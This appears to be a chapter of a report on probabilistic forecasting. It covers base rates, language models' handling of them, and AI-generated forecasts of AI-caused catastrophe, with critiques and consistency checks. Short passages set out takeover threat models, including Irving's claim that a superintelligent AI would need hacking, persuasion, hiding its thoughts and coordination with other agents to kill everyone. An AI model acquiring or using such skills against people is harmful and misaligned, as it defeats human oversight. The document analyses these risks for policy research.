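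Twenty years without an attack rule out only attack rates above about 15% a year, by the rule for event-free records in the fourth section. US computers produced four known false alarms in the seven months to June 1980, or about seven a year, so even at an attack rate of 15% a year, only about one alarm in 50 would have been real. Those months were unusually bad, but even with one false alarm a year, at most 13% of alarms would have been real, still far below the 99% launch threshold in the second section's example.

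An average over twenty years is a poor guide to the risk during a crisis. If the chance of an attack on a given occasion rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a warning from an alarm that is right 99% of the time implies a 50% chance of an attack instead of 1%.

Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, reports that major powers increasingly use AI in nuclear command systems, including to improve situational awareness. To calibrate a warning model, developers would need to know how often attacks happen, how often the model would detect one and how often it would raise a false alarm. Years of operation without an attack reveal only the false-alarm rate. Test launches show whether a satellite can detect a missile, but not what the start of a nuclear war looks like, so examples of attacks have to come from simulations. The attack displayed in 1979 was itself a simulation, and a model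 trained on such data would probably have assigned a high probability to its being real. Developers can make a model ignore displays that the sensors don't support, but they can't estimate the base rate of attacks from data that contain no real ones.

### One dam, three base rates

An event belongs to many reference classes, and each class has its own base rate. Suppose an old earth dam has sprung a new leak during extreme rain, and officials want to know how likely it is to fail this week. Suppose also that they have a record in which each case covers one dam for one week.

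| Reference class | Cases | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large dams, any week | 5,000,000 | 10 | 0.0002% | 0.0001–0.0004% |
| Old earth dams in extreme rain | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.1–0.7% |
| Old earth dams in extreme rain with a new leak | 30 | 3 | 10% | 2–27% |

The highest rate is 50,000 times the lowest, even though every count is correct, because the rate depends on which cases are counted. This is the reference class problem. Adding details to a class makes its members more like the case in question but leaves fewer of them, until the only member is this dam this week. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but people can disagree about which statistics are reliable. Thirty cases is a small sample, and it may be biased, because engineers investigate every failure but may never record a leak in a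 dam that held.

A forecaster can report the rates for several reference classes side by side, which stops anyone from quietly picking the class that gives the answer they want. Sometimes this is enough to settle the decision. If officials would act only above 30%, every rate falls below their threshold and they don't act. If their threshold is 1%, some rates fall above it and others below, so the officials still have to choose between classes. They should give no weight to the failure rate for all dams in any week, because they know about the rain and the leak.

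Another approach is to average the rates, but the result depends heavily on the formula. With equal weights, the plain average of the three is 3.4%, while averaging their log-odds gives 0.09%. It makes more sense to base the weights on the number of cases. Suppose the 0.3% rate for old earth dams in extreme rain counts as much as 100 cases of leaking dams. Adding the 30 real cases gives $(0.3+3)/(100+30)=2.5\%$. If it counts as only 20 cases, the answer is 6.1%. Someone still has to judge how similar the two kinds of case are, but expressing that judgment as a number lets others question it.

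A third option is to state a starting rate and then each adjustment to it. Take old earth dams in extreme rain, of which 6 failed and 1,994 held. Leaks had appeared in 3 of the 6 that failed and 27 of the 1,994 that held, so a leak has a likelihood ratio of about 37:

$$\frac{6}{1{,}994}\times\frac{3/6}{27/1{,}994}=\frac{3}{27}.$$

Odds of 3 to 27 are a probability of 10%, the same as in the narrowest class, because both use the same counts. But an engineer can now correct a single step of the calculation. If half the leaks in surviving dams went unrecorded, the true number is 54 rather than 27, and the probability is 5.3%. If an inspector then finds that the leaking water is clear, and clear water is four times as common in leaking dams that hold as in those that fail, the probability drops to 1.4%.

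This is usually the best of the three methods, as long as the forecaster doesn't count the same fact twice. Extreme rain already defines the starting reference class, so it can't also justify an upward adjustment. Wet ground below the dam may be another sign of the same leak.

### Moving a model to where events are rare

A system's base rate can also come from the cases its developers used to tune it. In the Kalshi questions that Nel used, 40% of the events happened, whereas dams almost never fail. If a model was tuned where events were common, its probabilities will be too high where they are rare. Bayes' rule gives the correction. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ as the two base rates,

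$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

Suppose a system tuned on data in which 30% of events happened gives a dam a 20% chance of failing, in a setting where only 0.3% of dams fail. Adjusting for the lower base rate multiplies the odds of 0.25 by $0.00301/0.429=0.0070$, which gives a probability of about 0.18%. This is below the 0.3% base rate because the original 20% was below 30%. The evidence was therefore mildly against failure, although a reader who saw "20%" would have thought the dam was in serious danger.

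The correction assumes that the evidence is as common among dams that fail as it was in the tuning data, and likewise among dams that hold. That can easily be false. If developers tuned the system on dams that engineers already suspected, many of the dams that held will have leaked too. A leak is much stronger evidence of failure among ordinary dams, so the corrected probability for an ordinary dam that leaks will be too low.

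The correction also fails if the system has already accounted for how rare the event is. An AI forecaster that has looked up the failure rate of dams might answer 0.3%, and the correction would reduce this to 0.002%, or one chance in 47,000. A simple check is to run the system on a few hundred ordinary dams. If its forecasts average about 0.3%, it needs no correction for the base rate.

The formula does not correct other errors in its inputs. If the new base rate is really 3%, the answer in the example should be 1.8%, ten times as high. If events to which the system gave 20% happened 40% of the time in the old setting, the answer should be 0.47%. Developers therefore need to fix the calibration in the old setting before applying the formula, and users should see results for both the best estimate of the new base rate and the highest plausible one.

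### How language models use base rates

*CogBias* (2026) cites two early studies of base-rate neglect in language models. In one, from 2024, GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as humans did. In the other, stating the problem as counts ("10 out of 1,000") reduced the error.

Current models have largely solved the textbook base-rate problem. In one experiment in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, models received a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and a test's error rates, and had to give the probability after a positive result. Jhang measured how far their answers moved with the base rate on a log-odds scale, where 0 means ignoring the base rate and 1 means using it fully. The models, which included versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well as the small open model Qwen3-8B, scored close to 1 and made very small errors.

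In a follow-up pilot, Jhang put similar problems into stories. Qwen3-8B's answers were now wrong by 30 percentage points on average, and those of GPT-4o-mini, another small model, by 11. Each figure comes from only four problems, and both models are far from the current frontier. But the contrast with the earlier results suggests that extracting a base rate from a text can be harder than calculating with it.

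A model that is too sure of the evidence can also end up ignoring the base rate. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models estimated who was the doctor about as well as people do, though more rigidly. In at least 99% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the probability that the person who performed surgery is the doctor is 100% whatever the base rate. When Claude estimated those shares before answering, all 210 of its answers were 100%. This is nearly right in a hospital, but a missile-warning model that gave false alarms a probability of zero would treat every alarm as a certain attack.

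In real forecasting, nobody supplies the base rate. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small models on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, 15% of which had resolved "yes". The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Forecast | Average probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model without news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Model with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Model with news, stricter filter and base-rate instruction | 39% | 0.184 |
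| 15% every time | 15% | 0.127 |
| Market price | | 0.074 |

News articles made the model slightly better at ranking the questions but pushed its probabilities far too high. Lu and Zhang suggest that it treats any relevant article as strong evidence. Telling it to consider base rates and discount speculation helped, but they tightened the article filter at the same time, so it's unclear how much the instruction contributed. Every version did worse than a constant forecast of 15%, though nobody would have known that figure in advance. The models are old and small, but the mistake is a natural one for any system that searches the news, because journalists write more about a dam that might fail than about the thousands that are fine.

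Better AI systems forecast very well when a data series supplies the reference class, as it does for the half of ForecastBench's questions that software generates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, two months before any AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. It thinks models may have an advantage on the generated questions because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. Good Judgment objects that some platform questions are of the same kind, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. If so, even the platform results are limited evidence that AI can choose a sensible reference class for a one-off event.

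Asking a model for a base rate first seems to improve its forecasts only a little. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tried 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases it would happen | −0.014 |
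| Start from the frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, no prompt improved forecasts by a statistically significant amount, but the "Bayesian reasoning" prompt made them significantly worse. With that prompt, forecasts were an average of 20 points from 50% instead of 13, though the models presumably had no better evidence. A simpler analysis did find significant gains from the two frequency prompts, but a second study that combined them with other instructions found no robust improvement. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may consider base rates without a reminder. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the choice of model made the biggest difference in the first four quarters of Metaculus's tournaments for bots. A user should therefore ask for the base rate mainly to make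 a forecast easier to check, rather than to make it much more accurate.

### Do base rates blind forecasters to change?

A base rate is drawn from the past, and some of the worst forecasts come from people who didn't notice that the world had changed. Until recently, AI had solved no famous open problems in mathematics, so anyone who relied on that record to forecast 2026 was badly wrong. Similarly, a dam's record from drier decades may be of little use in predicting how it will perform next winter.

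Departing from the base rate clearly can pay. On Lu and Zhang's 500 questions, market prices scored 0.074 against 0.127 for the constant 15%, so traders who considered each case separately did much better than someone who knew only the overall rate. The small model also considered each case separately, and did much worse. What matters is the size of the departure as well as its direction. If the true probability is $t$ and the base rate is $b$, moving to $p$ improves the expected Brier score when

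$$(p-t)^2<(b-t)^2 .$$

Adjusting a forecast away from the base rate improves it only if the adjustment is in the right direction and less than twice as large as it should be. With a base rate of 15% and a true probability of 25%, any forecast between 15% and 35% is better than the base rate, but a forecast of 49% is much worse.

Evidence about human forecasters supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 55,463 written explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament with the accuracy of the forecasts. Forecasters who compared the event with similar past cases tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.28). Those who reasoned only from the details of the case, which psychologists call the inside view, tended to be less accurate, as did those who relied on gut feeling or expressed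 extreme confidence. But explanations that dealt with concrete facts and timing were associated with higher accuracy. These are only correlations, and better forecasters may just write better explanations. Still, they suggest that useful departures from a base rate start from a comparison with similar cases and rest on specific facts.

A real change in conditions is often a reason to choose a different reference class rather than to abandon base rates. Forecasters who had used only AI progress since 2024 would have made fewer of the errors that Todd lists. But a recent trend is also a reference class, and sometimes a bad one. In the study by Merrill and colleagues, the models that followed the early growth of measles cases would have done better with the record of how past seasons ended.

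### The requirement

A forecast for an irreversible decision should show the starting rate, the class it comes from, the number of cases and events behind it, and each adjustment with its reason. For the leaking dam, that takes only a few lines:

- Start: 0.3%, from 6 failures in 2,000 weeks of extreme rain at old earth dams.
- New leak: multiply the odds by 18, half the recorded ratio, because surviving dams probably had unrecorded leaks.
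- Clear water: divide the odds by 4, on the inspector's judgment.
- Result: 1.4%. Without the inspector's judgment it would be 5%.

An agency with a threshold of 3.3% can see that its decision depends on whether the water is clear, and can send someone to check again. If the forecaster considered another reference class, the forecast should include that class's rate too. If no class is usable, the forecaster should say so rather than use a rate from events that have little in common with this one.

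An AI can write a plausible derivation for a number it reached in some other way, so users should check that the steps produce the stated result. Karvetski and colleagues found that agreement between the forecast and its explanation was the strongest positive sign of accuracy in the tournament data. Users can also change one fact and rerun the system. If they change the water from clear to muddy and the forecast stays at 1.4%, the adjustment for clear water was never part of the calculation.

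## Forecasts of events with no precedent

A forecaster who finds no usable reference class can say so and decline to give a probability, but people often want one most when an event has never happened. A global catastrophe caused by AI has no base rate, and no forecaster has a record of predicting such catastrophes. Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless published AI models' estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe, with weekly updates.

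### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The institute's dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), combines forecasts from four models. According to the launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), these are the highest scorers on an index of AI capabilities, limited to one per model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model does its own web research and gives a short rationale with its probabilities, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The dashboard reports the equally weighted median of the models' forecasts.

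A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Forecasts depend heavily on this definition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. AIRO's estimate for almost the same period is less than 0.5%. But the experts' examples of a catastrophe were much smaller, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

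The table compares AIRO with human forecasts on similar questions. The 2026 experts belong to a standing panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* discusses their answers. Hadshar and the institute summarized the 2022 figures, which come from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
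|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

AIRO also gives 0.01% for the next 12 months. For 2050, its four models range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) puts the 2050 figure at under 5%. The dashboard changes weekly, so the figure may have moved by a point or more, which is a reason not to read much into the exact number.

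AIRO's figures are very close to those of the tournament's experts. This may be a coincidence, but the tournament's results are public, and the models may be repeating published estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models a question from a survey of AI researchers about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Without web access, the models gave a median answer of 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk concludes that the models' position is unlikely to be an independent judgment. If AIRO's four models were also trained on the same sources, their forecasts are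 closer to one independent forecast than to four.

The institute uses AI models partly because they can answer questions about many dates and levels of harm without tiring, and can update when the news changes. These features make the forecasts convenient, but the reason to trust them is AI's parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the institute says gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may be the state of the art. That parity was measured on questions that have already resolved, and it provides little evidence about the accuracy of even ordinary forecasts of 1%. The institute also cautions that AIRO's forecasts are different. It describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people and calls its forecasts under different policies preliminary.

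### The yearly risks behind the figures

Nobody can check AIRO's long-range figures against outcomes yet, but anyone can check them against each other. If $F(t)$ is the probability that a catastrophe happens by year $t$, the average yearly risk between $t_1$ and $t_2$, given that none has happened before, is

$$1-\left(\frac{1-F(t_2)}{1-F(t_1)}\right)^{1/(t_2-t_1)} .$$

AIRO also puts the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause at 0.04% within 12 months, 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. Subtracting the AI-caused share leaves the risk from everything else, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics.

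| Period | Yearly risk from AI | Yearly risk from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | about 0.1% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | about 0.1% |

The forecasts in the AI column are consistent with each other, but they imply changes in yearly risk that the headline figures hide. The yearly risk rises fourteenfold after the first year, doubles after 2030 and halves after 2050. The rise makes sense if AI becomes much more capable. The fall could reflect an assumption that safeguards will improve, but it could also come from uncertainty alone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, with a 2% risk of catastrophe every year, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is 0.4%. After 20 years with no catastrophe and no improvement in safety, the harmless case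 has become more likely and the yearly risk has fallen to 0.29%.

The other column is harder to defend. It's difficult to see why nuclear wars and pandemics would become six times as likely after September 2027 and then about half as likely after 2030. AI might help someone start a pandemic without being its direct cause, but that wouldn't explain the fall. The 12-month figures are probably too low compared with the rest, perhaps because the models give very small numbers whenever a period sounds short.

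AIRO's forecast of AI risk averages about 0.11% a year over the whole period to the end of 2030, eleven times its forecast for the next 12 months. Someone who would act at a yearly risk of 0.05% should take precautions based on the first figure but not the second. Both figures can be right if the risk is about to rise steeply, but then the user should know that the forecast depends on that rise. Asking the models for a separate forecast for each year would show whether they predict it.

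Part of the pattern may come from taking medians. Three models can each be perfectly coherent and still have incoherent medians, as in this invented example:

| | AI-caused | Other causes | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Model 2 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Model 3 | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 7% |

Each model's first two numbers add up to its third, but the medians are 2%, 2% and 7%. If every model gives 2050 a higher probability than 2030, the median will too, so it is unremarkable that AIRO's figures rise with time. Averages would preserve both this order and the sums, but one extreme model can move an average of four a long way. It is better to check each model separately before combining them.

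AIRO's conditional forecasts can also be checked for consistency. The forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when the best AI of March 2027 was assumed to score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. The 75th percentile is the middle of the upper half of outcomes, so if that half carries roughly 1.42 times the average risk, the lower half must carry roughly 0.58 times. A factor much higher than 0.58 at the 25th percentile would therefore be inconsistent with the 75th-percentile result.

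### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use numbers like these at all. They write about human extinction, but the argument applies almost unchanged to a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways: by the frequency of similar events, by a theory of how the event comes about, or by a record of good forecasts.
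2. Nothing similar to an AI catastrophe has happened.
3. Nobody has a reliable theory of how likely one is.
4. Nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting unique or very rare events.
5. Governments should not restrict people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject.
6. So governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

They have no objection to such forecasts as research, or as an aid to private decisions.

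The second premise is mostly right. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps much in predicting whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. Forecasters might hope to extrapolate from smaller harms, as astronomers estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Harford sees this as an advantage of AIRO, which also forecasts smaller, observable losses of life and money.

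Extrapolating from small accidents to large ones requires knowing how frequency falls with size. An accident that kills 800 million people is eight tenfold steps larger than one that kills 8. If accidents become 3 times rarer at each step, the largest are about 6,600 times rarer than the smallest. If they become 10 times rarer, the largest are 100 million times rarer. For asteroids, physics and a long record of impacts help to establish this relation. Nobody knows it for AI, and an AI seizing power may be a different kind of event from a small accident.

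The third premise is also fair. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading approaches to modeling these risks and sets out an agenda of open questions from a workshop of 22 experts. A field at that stage has ideas for theories but no tested theory.

The premise about skill is overstated. Narayanan and Kapoor support it with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that it states 1% when the true probability is lower. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is undetectable.

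These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, and chance differences between those events outweigh the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough on either score. F and G disagree on only one question in a hundred, so an evaluator who used only the questions on which G says 1% would need about 1,000. In another of their examples, one forecaster says 1% and the other says one in a million. If the second is right, about 300 comparable cases would almost certainly be enough to show that 1% is too high. Evaluators can therefore measure exaggeration of small probabilities when comparable cases exist. None exist for an AI catastrophe, so this premise adds little to the one about similar events.

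They also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue, mistakenly, that unsure forecasters should state the top of their range because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a wrong forecast of 0%. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 1% equally likely to be correct gets the best expected score by stating the average, 0.55%, as under any proper scoring rule. A better reason they give is that people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. A reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Only 9% of the superforecasters had attended one. Models trained on what such people write may be biased in the same way.

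### What governments can do with an unreliable number

A government that rejects a forecast still acts on some probability (see section 2). If a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 1,000, declining it makes sense only if the risk of the catastrophe is below 0.1%. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

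How much the unreliability matters also depends on the threshold. Every forecast for 2050 in the first table, from 0.73% to 6%, is above the 0.1% threshold, so a government that trusted any of them would adopt the safeguard if it had to decide once for the whole period. If the safeguard cost 30 instead of 1, the threshold would be 3%. The forecasts from AIRO and the tournament's experts would then justify the safeguard, while those from the 2026 panel and the superforecasters would not. The decision would depend on which forecast the government trusted, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's objection a serious one. Their example is a restriction on releasing open models, which would burden particular companies and users. Those people could reasonably object that the government had no good reason to believe 6% rather than 2%.

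Forecasts of relative changes in risk may be more trustworthy than forecasts of absolute levels. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the experts overstated both figures tenfold, the risk would still rise by a factor of five, which would help a government rank the dangers and choose which abilities to monitor. But whether a safeguard is worth its price depends on the absolute increase, which would be 0.12 percentage points a year instead of 1.2, so the government can't tell how much to spend without knowing the size of the error.

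Even the ratio assumes that the same error affects both numbers. A question's wording can change the answer far more than any real difference in risk. According to another comment on the tournament's announcement, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, though the tournament had not tested this. Asking AIRO's models each question both ways would take very little effort.

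### Consistency checks

Since there are no outcomes to score, researchers have looked for other tests. The cheapest is to ask a model logically related questions and see whether its probabilities fit together. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, did this with two systems that classify texts. Each text had exactly one of three labels. They asked whether a label applied, whether it did not, whether one of the other two did, and which of the three did. Among the relations that must hold are

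$$P(X)+P(\text{not }X)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(X_1)+P(X_2)+P(X_3)=1 .$$

Jev, a commercial model built to output probabilities for automated decisions, missed the first relation by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between its answers would explain. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14. The general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B missed the first relation by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its internal scores for "yes" and "no". Neither model is among the most capable, and in earlier work that the researchers cite, GPT-5 satisfied the first relation almost perfectly.

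Average error in percentage points is too crude a measure for forecasts of rare events. If a model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% and the chance of no catastrophe at 98%, the two fall only 1.5 points short of 100%, but the second implies a 2% risk, four times the first. Checks on small probabilities should therefore use the ratio between the risk estimates.

Failing a coherence check proves that the forecasts are flawed, because some coherent set of forecasts would score better whatever happens. In this example, 1.25% and 98.75% would have a better total Brier score than 0.5% and 98% whether or not the catastrophe happened. Passing does not prove that the forecasts are accurate, since a model could pass by answering 6% and 94%, or 0.006% and 99.994%.

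### Splitting the event into steps

A forecaster can also split a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities. Engineers assess nuclear reactors in a similar way. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions a US study of five plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

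Some steps toward an AI catastrophe are easier to study than the catastrophe as a whole. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an essay by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who argues that a superintelligent AI would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and coordinating with other AI agents. Researchers can already test models for each skill, but they can't test whether an AI with all four would use them to kill everyone, or whether people would stop it.

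Multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to a disaster also magnifies small errors in each estimate. Five steps with a 50% chance each give a 3.1% chance of disaster, but the result is 1.0% if each chance is really 40%, and 7.8% if each is 60%. Treating related steps as independent can cause a larger error, as it does with medical tests when the same sedative can distort all of them. A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster, so the total is too low if the forecaster has missed another.

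Splitting a forecast is still worthwhile because it gives people something specific to dispute, and because a total alone is little help in deciding what to do. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast the demand for computing power. They had not thought seriously about what form that computing power would take, so even a perfect forecast of demand would not have helped them foresee laptops. Similarly, a government can't tell from a 6% chance of catastrophe whether to spend on computer security or vaccines.

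### The Persuasion Tournament and its resolved questions

Another substitute for a track record is to test forecasters on earlier events related to the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best evidence on how well this works. From June to October, participants forecast risks up to 2100 along with many shorter-term questions, and could earn money by persuading others. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute reports that few participants changed their minds.

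The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. Those who did this most accurately gave lower probabilities of disaster. Their accuracy is some evidence of good judgment, but it could equally mean that they understood the other participants well. If everyone shared a mistake, the people who predicted the mistaken answers would get the best scores.

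Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the resolved questions. Three years of outcomes therefore did not show which group to believe about the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, for which the experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters'.

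The forecasts for 2030 won't help much either. The experts gave an AI catastrophe by then a 0.35% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%, a 35-fold difference. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 1.003.

Earlier events can show which of two groups forecasts better only if the groups' forecasts for those events differ. According to the tournament's report, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-term indicators. Suppose the worried group gives each event a 40% chance and the unworried group gives it 35%. Even if 40% is correct, it would take about 560 independent questions of this kind, on average, before the outcomes favored the worried group's forecasts by 20 to 1.

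The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second project to find better questions. It reports bringing together 22 domain experts and skeptics. The experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their beliefs the most. This is a better use of short-term questions than a general accuracy contest, but it tests only the views that the two sides managed to connect to something observable. A forecaster could be right about every development up to 2030 and still be wrong about what happens when an AI becomes powerful enough to no longer need people.

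### Panels of models tested on similar tasks

Lorenz and Fritz tested AI models on quantities that have known answers but resemble ones that cannot be observed. Their method imitates a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and revise. Language models play the mediator and the experts, each of whom has a different professional background. The method passes if its estimates are accurate where someone can check them and improve when the models receive relevant evidence.

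In the first test, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 played a panel of five experts who estimated how often a particular AI agent succeeds at hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. On three benchmarks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other agents' results as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. In the second test, the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation turned negative, then rose to 0.92 or more when the names were restored.

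These are good results, and they come from models about a year old. But the success rates are ordinary percentages, and an average error of five points is too coarse to show whether a 1% risk is really 0.1%. The panels were also overconfident. The true value fell within the range that panelists considered plausible in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the worst miss came when an agent outperformed all those the panel had seen, which matters here because an unprecedented event is always outside the range of what forecasters have seen.

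When the researchers repeated three earlier studies of human experts, the models agreed with the experts on most quantities. The largest differences were in long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, where all the panels, human and AI, were least certain. AIRO's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are also long-range extrapolations. AI panels like these are probably useful for estimating individual steps that resemble the test tasks, such as how often a certain attack on a hospital's computers would succeed, but the tests give little reason to trust their estimates of the probability of the whole catastrophe.

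### The requirement

Anyone who publishes a probability for an unprecedented event should label it as untested, check each model's forecasts for coherence, and report any failures. Such a forecast should never be the sole basis for an irreversible decision. For AIRO's 2050 figure, the label might read: "The estimate is 6%. Nobody has tested these models on comparable events. Estimates from individual models range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The same models imply a yearly risk of 0.01% now and 0.29% after 2030."

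A forecast does not settle a choice alone if the choice would still be right with a probability ten times lower or higher, or if separate evidence, such as a safety test, supports the choice. This rule applies to reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones. A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't take them back. A forecast of a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in the next 12 months is not enough to justify publication, because the forecasting models behind it also imply a much higher risk soon afterward, and nobody has shown that either figure is right.

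Critics can object to the ban on relying on the forecast alone for two reasons. First, better evidence may never come in time. Irving puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision, and expects the basic disagreements to remain until it is too late to change course. Requiring corroboration then favors the status quo, and continuing to build more powerful AI may be the irreversible choice. Second, human judgments about AI catastrophe are just as untested as AI forecasts. Officials who set the forecast aside will rely on their own impressions, which they neither publish as numbers nor check for coherence.

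*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using AI forecasts to decide when to regulate AI development. A government or outside agency would run forecasting models on AI companies' code and research notes to estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development, which would end once the forecast fell. Abaluck leaves the exact threshold open. The models would first be tested on more frequent events, such as security incidents short of a disaster.

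Most of this is compatible with the rule. Officials can lift a pause, so an untested forecast may be a good enough reason to start one, although a long pause causes losses that nobody can recover. Ending the pause is different, because a company that resumes may build something that nobody can undo. The forecast could fall because the danger has passed, but it could also fall because the company has hidden something or because a new version of the forecasting model gives lower numbers. Abaluck also suggests an extensive human audit during the pause, and the rule would require the company to pass it before resuming.

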